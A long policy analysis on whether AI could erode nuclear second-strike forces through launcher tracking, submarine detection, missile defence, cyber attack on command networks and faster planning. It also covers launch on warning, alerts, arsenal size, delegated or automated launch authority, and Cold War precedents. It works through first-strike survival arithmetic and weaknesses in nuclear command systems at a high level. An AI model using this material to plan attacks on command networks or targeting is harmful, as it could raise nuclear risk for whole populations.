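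Other sensors reach further. Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, may work at 50 to 100 kilometres, but it reveals the searching ship's position. Pimpale thinks satellite lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres, though not through cloud. A submarine's wake is faint when it is deep and moving slowly, and neither lasers nor radar can penetrate sea ice. A defender can also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys.

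The figure for the Yellow Sea makes China's submarines look easier to find, and in some ways they are. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* (2025) argues that no other navy's submarines are nearly as quiet or reliable as America's. But the United States would have to search in waters that China defends. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) explains that China and Russia keep their missile submarines in "bastions" near home, where ships, aircraft and mines can threaten anyone hunting them. The American fleet also shrank from 96 attack submarines in 1985 to 50 in 2022, and in a war it would need them for many other tasks.

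Stefanick argues that the same new sensors will help defenders more than hunters, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near home than across a distant ocean. He expects that for the next 20 years and beyond, all three countries will keep some submarines that could survive and retaliate. His claim is about whole fleets, so a country with only a few submarines at sea could still reasonably worry about losing most of them.

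His argument also assumes that both sides improve their sensors at a similar pace. Pimpale disputes this, arguing that a large AI lead could put one side many years ahead. Engineers can improve drones and signal processing quickly, while a new submarine would take five to seven years even if AI did most of the design. Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years. As a partial precedent, the American navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, when they were noisy and at first had to pass through narrow waters to reach their patrol areas. Winter-Levy accepts that such periods could return, but says the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

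### Shooting down missiles

An interceptor has to hit a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, during a flight that lasts half an hour. AI could predict trajectories more quickly and help engineers design lighter, cheaper interceptors. It might also get better at telling warheads from decoys, one of the hardest parts of missile defense. A light decoy travels like a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it. Software needs good data on decoys to learn the difference, but rivals have good reason to withhold that data. Winter-Levy adds that they could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt an opponent's training data.

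The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting. If each interceptor hit or missed independently, crews who fired four at a warhead would have a 96 percent chance of stopping it. They could engage only 11 warheads this way, and would have a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. A decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool others too, so the real chance would be lower.

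Pimpale imagines around 100,000 cheap interceptors in orbit. The idea dates from the 1980s, and the American missile defence programme Golden Dome has revived it. Because interceptors in low orbit keep moving relative to the ground, few are close enough to any one launch site at a given moment, so a country needs many in orbit for every missile it wants to stop. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, and would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars up front. The country would have to keep replacing the satellites as they fell out of orbit. Stein, Lewis and Lair also think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

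Orbital interceptors would work best against mobile launchers, each of which carries only one missile. A submarine can fire many missiles in quick succession and overwhelm the few interceptors overhead. Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a weapon. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a claimed range of thousands of miles.

No country can expect to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack in the next few years, with or without AI. Countries worry more that a first strike might leave them with only a small force to retaliate with, because a rival's modest defence could stop a much larger share of that force.

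### Cyber attack on NC3

AI has its most direct advantage in cyber attack, which is almost entirely a matter of software and intelligence. Pimpale points to Mythos, an Anthropic model that has found software vulnerabilities. But Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system, and more likely to confuse it, slow it down or make its operators doubt it. Winter-Levy calls cyber attack the most uncertain part of the question, and Lalwani says many parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are already vulnerable to some kind of attack.

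An attacker would face several obstacles. Many NC3 systems have no internet connection, though malware such as the Stuxnet worm has reached isolated systems before. States also use different software and radio frequencies as backups, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Malware would probably need to stay hidden inside a network for a long time, and if the defender found it, the intrusion might look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The attacker also can't safely test its malware on the real network, so it has to build a model of the network while knowing little about a system its owner keeps secret.

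Even an attack that only caused delay could matter. A state that loses ten minutes of a 30-minute warning may lose its chance to launch its silo missiles. Orders to submarines are also at risk. According to Pimpale, the United States sends these orders by very-low-frequency radio from large stations on land, which an attacker could easily target. Backup aircraft transmit at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts from the land stations, so an attacker might be able to jam the aircraft's signals.

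But cutting these links would not reliably prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed. Russia's Soviet-era Perimeter system can reportedly pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if they lose contact with the leadership. Pimpale also thinks that a state with enough buried cables could keep its links to its silos.

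### The encryption discoveries of 2026

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages and helps the recipient check who sent them, so an attacker that could break it might read a rival's military traffic or forge an order. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published results from one of its AI models on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result was a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. In *Feds*, a news report for The Record, Matishak and Martin (2026) say that Anthropic saw no practical consequences for today's security systems but had less long-term confidence in this kind of encryption.

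Two days later, the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say which algorithms it affected, but he expected use of the discovery to remain "the domain of national security".

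These warnings do not show that anyone's NC3 was affected. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, but it had never approved those methods for national security systems. Matishak and Martin note that the agency did not say anyone had broken them. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

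A Russian or Chinese planner has less reason to be calm. American and British officials have confirmed that they know of a weakness in encryption now in use and have kept the details secret. The planner cannot tell whether the weakness affects his country's nuclear networks. He could replace the encryption, but would have to choose the replacement without knowing what the Americans had found.

### Faster planning and decision

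In Lieber and Press's scenario, planners had to assign thousands of warheads to 799 aim points and make them arrive in the right order. Against mobile launchers, such a plan becomes outdated as the launchers move. AI could keep revising it, and could also summarise intelligence for leaders faster than human staff. A defender might then fear that the attacker could exploit a brief opportunity before anyone on the defending side understood what was happening.

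There is little public evidence that AI provides this advantage. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making while humans kept authority. That September, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision-making on nuclear use. He considered language models too unreliable for intelligence analysis that feeds into nuclear decisions. Models have improved greatly since then, but there is no data from a real nuclear exchange to test them on.

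AI also cannot shorten a missile's flight or rehearse a surprise attack against a real opponent. Pimpale considers coordination one of the biggest uncertainties in a first strike, because preparations would take months and involve several military services, and a single leak could put the defender on alert. The attacker's leader would also have to trust the plan. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe, let alone act on, a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

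A defender can slow a fast planner by feeding it false information or hiding its own forces better. But Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising, even if its systems are no faster.

### What planners can no longer rule out

Ten years ago, a planner could dismiss some threats because they needed an algorithm nobody had found, or more expert labour than any country could supply. Those reasons are weaker now that AI is solving long-standing mathematical problems and, according to the US government, finding weaknesses in encryption. AI has not changed the physical limits. Magnetic signals still fade with the cube of distance, clouds still block lasers, and factories still need time to build satellites. Rivals can also still hide the data that software would need to learn from. Recent progress should therefore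 raise concern about cyber attack and image analysis much more than about missile defence.

The same progress can help the side that is hiding, as the Subversionists at RAND's workshops suggested. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's own view of AI as a possible "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Burdette 2026), recommends that the American military use AI for deception and cyber resilience. A country that is behind in AI may not be able to match a rival's deceptive software, but it can still use simple concealment, such as netting hung over a road. That option is the best reply to Pimpale's argument about mobile launchers, but it helps less against cyber attack, where the defender may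 have to find flaws in its own software before a more advanced AI does.

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether a rival can turn AI into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. He and Lalwani think the threatened state will usually adapt in time, but they say that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. They also point out that the threatened state would see thousands of new interceptors or an ocean full of sensors in time to respond, but might miss a sudden improvement in image analysis.

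| Fear | Feasibility in late 2026 | Main obstacle | How easily a rival could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking mobile launchers | Partial, and improving quickly; reliable tracking of a whole dispersed force looks out of reach | Following every launcher through tunnels, nets and decoys | Partly: it can count satellites but cannot judge the software |
| Finding submarines | Low for American submarines; higher for Chinese and Russian ones, but not for whole fleets | Ocean noise, short sensor ranges and defended waters | Partly: large sensor networks are hard to hide, but better signal processing is not |
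| Missile defence | A few warheads at most; a large attack would overwhelm it | Decoys, and the number of interceptors needed | Fairly easily for the number of interceptors, less so for their ability to spot decoys |
| Cyber attack on NC3 | Disruption or delay is plausible; there is no public evidence that anyone could disable a whole system | Getting into isolated networks, and testing malware without being noticed | Hardly at all, unless it finds the intrusion |
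| Faster planning and decision | Likely for routine staff work; unknown for nuclear decisions | Missile flight times, untested plans and leaders' doubts | Hardly at all |

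## What does each change of posture buy, and at what risk?

A government worried about its missile trucks needs a different remedy from one worried about its command network, and the quickest remedy does not always address the worry. Governments have four main options: launch on warning, a higher alert level, a larger arsenal, and delegated or automated authority to launch. A larger arsenal adds usable warheads, while launch on warning and higher alert keep more of them from being destroyed. Delegated or automated authority gets valid launch orders to more of the warheads that survive. These options help warheads get past the rival's defences only by sending more than those defences can handle.

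| Response | Silos hit by accurate missiles | Mobile launchers tracked | Submarines found | Missile defence | Attack on command networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Helps a lot if the warning works | Helps a little | No help | Helps, by getting more missiles away | Makes matters worse |
| Higher alert | Makes launch on warning possible | Helps launchers that leave their garrisons | Helps, by putting more boats at sea | Helps a little | Helps a little |
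| Larger arsenal | Helps | Helps, unless launchers share a weakness | Helps only if it includes submarines | Helps only if warheads grow too | No help |
| Delegated or automated authority | Saves a few minutes | No help | No help | No help | Helps |

### Launch on warning

A state that launches on warning relies on its sensors, its communications and its leader's judgement instead of hardened silos. In the earlier example of 400 silo missiles, an attack with two warheads per silo would leave about 16. If the warning and the order both arrive in time, the state can launch all 400 before they are hit. A planner who puts the chance of that at 70 percent expects to launch 285 missiles on average, and one who puts it at only 30 percent still expects to launch 131. But the actual number would be close to either 400 or 16, and a rival who can break into the warning network may be able to determine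 which.

Launch on warning is a poor answer to the fear of cyber attack. In the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, the physicist Frank von Hippel quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who warned that intruders could corrupt the data a president would use to decide whether to launch. Corrupted data could hide a real attack or show a false one. A state that rides out an attack before retaliating is not exposed to these problems in the same way, because it does not act on the data alone.

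The posture also does nothing to protect submarines, because satellites can't detect an approaching torpedo. It gives mobile launchers little protection against cruise missiles fired from nearby, which may arrive before anyone has confirmed the attack. It helps more against missile defence, because a defence that could stop most of 16 warheads could not stop most of 400.

Launch on warning is cheap for the United States, which already owns the satellites and radars. Von Hippel calls low cost its main advantage. Costlow (2024) quotes that line in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, which accuses von Hippel of errors of policy, strategy and operations. A state without early-warning satellites would need years to build them, and it would also have to keep warheads mounted on its missiles. Once the equipment exists, a government can adopt or drop the posture by changing its plans, but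 a rival has no good way to check that the change is real. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that American policy already leaves the president free to ride out an attack, which would give advisers longer to work out what had happened.

Launch on warning could most obviously lead to nuclear war through a false alarm. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, estimates that a president would have at most twelve minutes to decide whether to launch. The posture could also lead to nuclear war without any error. A Carnegie Endowment (2022) study of American land-based missiles predicts that precise conventional weapons will become a growing threat to silos over the medium term. An attack with such weapons would force the president to choose between losing the missiles and starting what could be a large nuclear war. Under launch on warning, the president would have to make that choice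 before anyone knew whether the incoming warheads were nuclear.

AI might make false alarms rarer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or spot a faulty sensor. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster detection could give a leader more time to think. But developers would have to train such software on simulated attacks, and operators who trusted it too much might stop looking for its mistakes.

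#### Does it deter?

Supporters argue that launch on warning deters a first strike, because an attacker who may hit only empty silos has less reason to attack. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* makes this argument for the American policy.

The article replies to Montoya and Kemp, who argue in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* that the policy adds no deterrence. Using published figures for missile accuracy and silo hardness, they conclude that American missiles would survive in their silos. They think the American force might even be stronger after an attack, measured in weapons per target, because the attacker would have used up missiles too and its empty silos would no longer be worth hitting. Another War on the Rocks article cites simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of silo missiles probably survive.

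These results are far from the 16 surviving missiles in the example above. If two warheads were aimed at each of 400 silos, 200 missiles would survive only if each warhead had about a 29 percent chance of destroying its silo, and the example assumed 80 percent. Planners who fear that AI will help a rival build more accurate missiles will tend to assume the higher figure.

The United States, though, has a weak case for launch on warning as long as its submarines are safe. Those at sea carry some 700 to 900 warheads, so saving all 400 silo missiles would increase an already devastating retaliation by roughly half. An attacker undeterred by 700 warheads is unlikely to be deterred by another 400. The case becomes much stronger if American leaders come to believe that a rival can find the submarines. A state that keeps most of its weapons in silos and has few submarines gains far more from launch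 on warning, but it may also have the newest and least tested warning system.

### A higher alert level

Raising the alert level can mean mounting warheads, sending launchers out of their garrisons, loading bombers or putting more submarines to sea. It is mainly a response to the fear of a surprise attack on weapons at known locations.

Suppose a state keeps 100 mobile launchers in garrison and expects only 5 percent of them to survive a surprise attack. If it instead keeps 30 of them on patrol, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving, the expected number of survivors rises from 5 to 18.5. The state would need 370 launchers in garrison to get the same result. Patrols are therefore a tempting substitute for new weapons, but they would gain nothing if the rival could find launchers on patrol as easily as those in garrison.

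Higher alert also gives some protection against an attack on the command network. A Chinese launcher unit that has reached its launch site with a warhead mounted must receive only the final order, while one still in its garrison must receive a series of orders. Higher alert helps against missile defence only by preserving more warheads.

A government can lower its alert level almost as fast as it can raise it. The National Security Archive's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* describes how President Nixon secretly ordered a higher state of readiness in October 1969, during the Vietnam negotiations, and kept American bombers on higher alert for nearly three weeks. Staying on high alert is harder, because crews tire and submarines need repairs. A state that wants to keep more submarines at sea year-round eventually has to build more.

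Day to day, a warhead on a truck is easier to steal, damage or launch without permission than one in a guarded mountain store. A leader who distrusts his own officers has an extra reason to keep warheads in storage.

Raising the alert level in a crisis can set off the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, because a state preparing to attack would also mount warheads and disperse launchers. Lowering the alert is harder than raising it. Launchers returning to their garrisons are easy targets, so neither side wants to stand down first. The 1969 alert was a diplomatic manoeuvre, but a rival that had noticed it could have mistaken it for preparations to attack.

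### A larger arsenal

More launchers help against tracking, as in the earlier example of the 100 launchers. Silos can also help a state that no longer trusts its ability to hide launchers on the road, if it has more silos than missiles and the rival cannot tell which silos are loaded.

Suppose an attacker has 200 warheads, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If the defender keeps 100 missiles in 100 silos, the attacker can aim two warheads at each silo, and about four missiles survive. If the defender spreads the same 100 missiles among 300 silos, the attacker can target only 200 of the silos, with one warhead each, and about 47 missiles survive.

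If the attacker also has a defence that can stop 40 warheads, only seven of the 47 surviving missiles get through, assuming each carries one warhead. Building more silos can raise that to no more than 60, because there are only 100 missiles. If the defender instead adds 100 missiles and keeps 300 silos, about 93 survive and 53 get through. A state worried about both a first strike and missile defences therefore has to increase its warheads as well as its silos.

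A state could save money by putting several warheads on each missile, but this gives an attacker a better reason to strike first. If every silo holds a missile, an attacking warhead with an 80 percent chance of success destroys an average of 0.8 warheads when each missile carries one, and 2.4 when each carries three.

A larger arsenal doesn't help against an attack on the command system, since extra missiles are useless if their crews never get an order. It is also the slowest and most expensive of the four responses. North Korea, which has declared a policy of "exponentially" increasing its arsenal, gives some idea of the pace. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country has 60 to 100 weapons and can produce enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. At those rates, doubling the stockpile would take three to fourteen years. New silos and warheads are then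 likely to stay for decades, even if the fear that justified them goes away.

Larger forces could plausibly make nuclear war less likely, because a government that is sure enough its weapons will survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Horowitz suggests in a footnote that larger arsenals or better launch vehicles might also reduce a state's need for more dangerous uses of AI. If so, an arms control treaty that kept a weak state's arsenal small might push it towards automation.

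The argument works best for weapons that are hard to find and poorly suited to a first strike. It is weaker for missiles in silos, because a rival has to allow for their use against its own silos. Attacking America's loaded silos with 800 warheads would use nearly half of Russia's deployed warheads today, but less than a quarter if Russia doubled its deployed warheads. The defence of American policy in War on the Rocks similarly argues that launch under attack becomes more important if Russia's arsenal grows well beyond America's. A Russian build-up could therefore make American leaders less willing to wait, even if it let Russia's leaders feel safer about waiting.

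### Delegated and automated authority

Delegating launch authority is meant to address the fear that an attack will kill the leader or cut the links to the forces. It costs almost nothing and needs only a signature. In principle, the leader can cancel it just as easily, but the cancellation has to travel over those same links and may not arrive if an attack has cut them. Delegation does not help hide launchers or get warheads past interceptors.

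#### American predelegation, 1957 to 1964

President Eisenhower first allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States in the mid-1950s. In May 1957 he approved broader guidelines for emergencies when there was no time or no way to reach him, and detailed instructions followed in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command among those who held this authority.

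What a commander could do depended on the target, as documents published by the National Security Archive show:

- **Incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire on the United States.** Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons against these without consulting the president, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas.
- **An attack on American forces abroad.** A commander had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as his command's survival allowed. If he failed, or had to act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory.
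- **A strategic attack on the United States.** If the president could not be reached, the head of the Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet Union.

Eisenhower worried about how far delegation might spread. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions and did not want them to pass the authority down without his approval. Commanders' authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or a successor. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to warn crews of manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, a safeguard that is not possible with missiles.

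Even so, Burr notes that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. That fitted American strategy at the time, which called for early nuclear use in a major European war.

President Johnson approved nearly identical instructions in March 1964. Later that year, after his election opponent Barry Goldwater raised the subject, he publicly denied that any such authority existed. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites unnamed sources who said some elements were still in place in 1998. Because the policy was secret, it could make retaliation more likely after an attack on the president but could do little to deter one.

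#### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea, by contrast, published its plan. In September 2022 it passed a law under which, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads this as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership. South Korea and the United States had practised such strikes. Because the law responded to a fear of missiles and commandos, it is evidence of how states react to threats against their command, not of how they react to AI.

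"Automatically" probably does not mean that a machine decides. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) points out that the law also provides for a command organisation, appointed by Kim Jong Un, to help him all the way from decision to execution. Its authors think the likeliest arrangement is a recorded or written order, prepared in advance, to fire available weapons from set sites at set targets. They compare it with four others that Kim could have chosen:

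1. He could name a successor who takes over the decision, but a successor may become a rival.
2. He could give the order himself and leave the details to his officers, but he might be killed before giving it.
3. He could let officers launch if they lose contact with him, but they may misjudge what is happening.
4. He could allow that only for short-range weapons at the front and keep control of the rest.

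A prepared order suits a ruler who trusts no one else with the decision, but it carries three risks. Everything still depends on Kim, so his enemies have a strong reason to target him. If he doubts that the order would get through in wartime, he may feel pressure to use his weapons before he loses them. And if the wording is taken literally, conventional strikes on a few radio stations, or perhaps a cyber attack on the network, could count as endangering the command system.

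North Korea's revised constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026 and North Korea put online in November, goes further by letting Kim delegate authority for a nuclear counterstrike to the country's Nuclear Forces Command (Article 89). 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says this very probably describes existing plans and cites the 2022 law in support. In 2022, however, 38 North had found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. It is unclear from the published texts how much has changed. Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026) describes the article as an expansion of Kim's authority over nuclear forces, which is also accurate because he alone decides whether to delegate.

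#### Who automates?

Horowitz argues that how far a state automates its nuclear forces will depend largely on its confidence in its second strike. Automation may offer speed and endurance but reduce reliability. A state that trusts its existing forces has little reason to accept that tradeoff, while one that expects to be disarmed or decapitated may prefer a system that sometimes goes wrong to one that may never get to fire. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. He explains Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers similarly, since a country that feels weaker in conventional war may rely on nuclear weapons sooner.

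Horowitz also expects autocrats to be more tempted than elected leaders to automate nuclear launch. An autocrat may fear that soldiers will disobey a launch order, and with software, fewer people would be needed to carry it out. But militaries are usually cautious about new technology, which makes them less likely to automate.

The American evidence fits the theory so far. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues on protecting NC3 from cyber attack. North Korea also fits, but we can't tell from its case which part of the theory is right, because its ruler has both a vulnerable force and good reason to distrust his generals. China is harder to explain. Horowitz suggests that states less sure of their second strike may be less willing to promise human control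 over nuclear weapons, yet China made that promise jointly with the United States in November 2024. The promise isn't binding, so China may have given up little by making it.

Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in 1959, even though the United States had far more of them than the Soviet Union, because of doubts that the president could be reached in time. A state can be confident that its weapons will survive and still doubt its command network. If AI improves cyber attack faster than it improves the search for submarines, as seems likely, even states with well-hidden forces will feel some pressure to delegate.

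### Responses that add less risk

A state can often address the same fears without shortening the time leaders have to decide or increasing the number of people able to launch nuclear weapons. Most of the measures that do this make it safer to ride out an attack before responding.

**Redundant communications** are the closest substitute for delegation, because the leader stays in charge as long as one link survives. If three separate links each have a 60 percent chance of surviving an attack, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one does. The benefit disappears if one piece of malware or one broken cipher can disable all three, so the links need different software, different encryption and different physical routes.

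**Hardening** silos helps against missiles that are accurate but not perfect, though thicker concrete does nothing against cyber attack. If stronger silos cut a warhead's chance of success from 80 to 50 percent, an attack with two warheads on each of 400 silos leaves 100 missiles instead of 16.

A state can make **dispersal** safer by sending out some of its launchers without warheads. These look much the same as armed launchers in satellite images, so a rival would have to track them all. The unarmed launchers could not retaliate at once, but they would draw fire away from the armed ones.

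**Decoys** are cheap, but they can all fail at once. Suppose a state hides 100 launchers among 300 convincing decoys. An attacker with 200 weapons, each with a 95 percent chance of destroying its target, can target only half of the 400 vehicles, and about 52 launchers survive. If the attacker's software can recognise nine in ten decoys, only 130 possible targets remain. The attacker can then target all of them, some of them twice, and about two launchers survive. The defender might not know this had happened, so relying on decoys alone would be unwise.

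**Submarines** offer the best protection for states that can build quiet ones and keep them at sea, but they share some of the risks of the other changes. A submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads, so relying more on submarines would require China to keep more warheads mounted in peacetime. Orders may not reach a submarine, so a government that moves its deterrent to sea to escape tracking must either invest in communications that can survive an attack or give its captains instructions in advance, as Britain does with its sealed letters.

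## Has fear of unrealised weapons changed posture before?

Several times during the Cold War, governments reacted to rival weapons that did not exist. Enough documents are now public to compare what officials feared with what the other side had. Four cases are most relevant to AI. They are famous because the fears were large, and governments leave few records of fears they ignored. The cases can therefore show how a mistaken fear changes posture, but not how often it does.

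### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many American officials believed it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Bombers made up most of the American nuclear force, and a surprise missile attack could have destroyed them on the ground. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap". Ten days after taking office in January 1961, he ordered faster production of Polaris, a missile carried by submarines. In March he sped up production again, aiming for 29 submarines with 464 missiles. Shapley's *Promise and Power*, a biography of Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, describes expanding Polaris as the fastest way to close the gap.

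The missile gap did not exist. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), which the Office of the Historian has published. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating about 50 launchers and predicting 250 by mid-1963. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst at the time, later told The Real News that the Soviets had four. Their first missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so they were waiting for a smaller one while boasting of great missile strength in their propaganda. A CIA (1975) history attributes the dispute to a lack of information, which was remedied in late 1961 by spies, intercepted signals and photographs.

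The American build-up continued anyway. By September 1967, according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers in silos and 656 Polaris launchers, 192 more than Kennedy had planned in March 1961. Raymond Garthoff took part in a review of American forces after the new estimate. In his account, as Ellsberg recalled it, the reviewers asked whether the planned forces were enough, but nobody asked whether they were too many.

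Fear of the missile gap explains well why Kennedy sped up Polaris production. He acted before the new estimate, and submarines made sense because bombers were exposed on the ground. But the fear explains the final size of the force poorly, because officials kept enlarging it after they learned how few missiles the Soviets had. They also had other motives. According to Ellsberg, the Air Force wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and Shapley writes that the services used McNamara's counterforce strategy to justify more weapons.

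Political attacks made the mistake harder to admit. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that critics accused Kennedy of winning the election on false premises and called on him to resign. By then the Soviet force was also starting to grow, which gave American officials a new and better reason to keep what they had ordered. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964.

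### The Tallinn system and multiple warheads

In July 1964 an American satellite photographed two new Soviet missile sites with a layout analysts had never seen. One was outside Tallinn, the capital of Soviet Estonia, as Manteuffel recounts in *An enigma behind the curtain*. Analysts could not tell whether the sites were for shooting down aircraft, missiles or both. A missile defence across the western Soviet Union might have stopped much of an American retaliation.

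The Tallinn system turned out to be the S-200, an air defence system. Alert5's *How the S-200 lead Americans to arm ICBMs with MIRV warheads* (2019) says this mistake led the United States to put several warheads on each missile, each aimed at a different target. This design, known as MIRV, was meant to deliver more warheads than any defence could stop.

The documents support a weaker claim. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on the 1968 budget recommended MIRVs for 400 Minuteman missiles and for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. McNamara thought the ambiguous sites were probably meant for missile defence, but he wrote that the forces already planned could do enough damage even if those sites worked. The additional weapons were a hedge in case the Soviets both built a heavy missile defence and put accurate MIRVs on their own large missiles, which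 he called "unlikely, but possible in the early 1970's". He estimated that this would cost them about $30 billion over five years, raising their spending on strategic forces by roughly 40 percent.

McNamara had seen no evidence of a Soviet MIRV programme. An earlier memorandum, *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, traces the idea to American engineers' progress on these technologies, which led planners to ask what would happen if the Soviets duplicated it. The CIA's Sayre Stevens attacked similar reasoning in *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*. A colleague had designed a hypothetical missile defence to match a Soviet radar and some radio signals, shown mathematically that it would work, and then assumed that the Soviets were building it. Stevens replied that technical intelligence could only narrow down what a foreign weapon might be.

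The fear of missile defence had a real basis, because the Soviets were building one around Moscow. It also predated the Tallinn photographs. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that the United States was studying decoys and other ways to get through a missile defence by 1960, and that the Air Force sped up this work in 1961 as estimates of Soviet defences changed. So concern about Soviet missile defence probably helped produce MIRVs, while the Tallinn sites strengthened a case that officials were already making. MIRVs also let one missile cover several targets, which is useful even against a country without missile defences.

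According to a summary by the Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the same ambiguity to argue for an American missile defence until further intelligence showed that the Tallinn system was weak. By 1969, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* reported that the United States had built or planned enough to overwhelm a far greater defence than its analysts then expected. The MIRV programme went ahead anyway, and American submarine missiles still carry several warheads each.

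### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to develop ways of shooting down ballistic missiles, including from space. Soviet leaders said it was meant to stop them from retaliating after an American first strike. SDI never produced a working shield. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded early on that even prototypes of SDI's laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

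The evidence on the Soviet response is unusually good, because an official, Vitalii Kataev, kept copies of internal documents. Podvig used them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct two rounds of decisions. In July 1985 the leadership approved a large package of research on missile defences, space lasers and anti-satellite weapons. Most of the projects predated SDI, although the package looked like a direct answer to it. Work on the main space laser, Skif, had begun in 1976. The defence industry also included the Mir space station and ordinary reconnaissance satellites in the package, probably to secure their funding.

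The second round of Soviet countermeasures suited the threat better. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the United States refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and it had a detailed programme by July 1987. Engineers proposed missiles with shorter engine burns, to give the defence less time to hit them, and missiles that would spin to spread the heat of a laser. They also studied replacing a missile's single second stage with as many as ten, which would give the defence many targets early in the flight.

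The Soviet Union deployed none of these measures. They were contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. Podvig argues that having a cheap answer ready gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions. He rejects the popular view that SDI forced them to negotiate or strained their economy. On his evidence, SDI clearly caused the countermeasure plans, but its main effect on the 1985 package was to give the industry a new argument for it.

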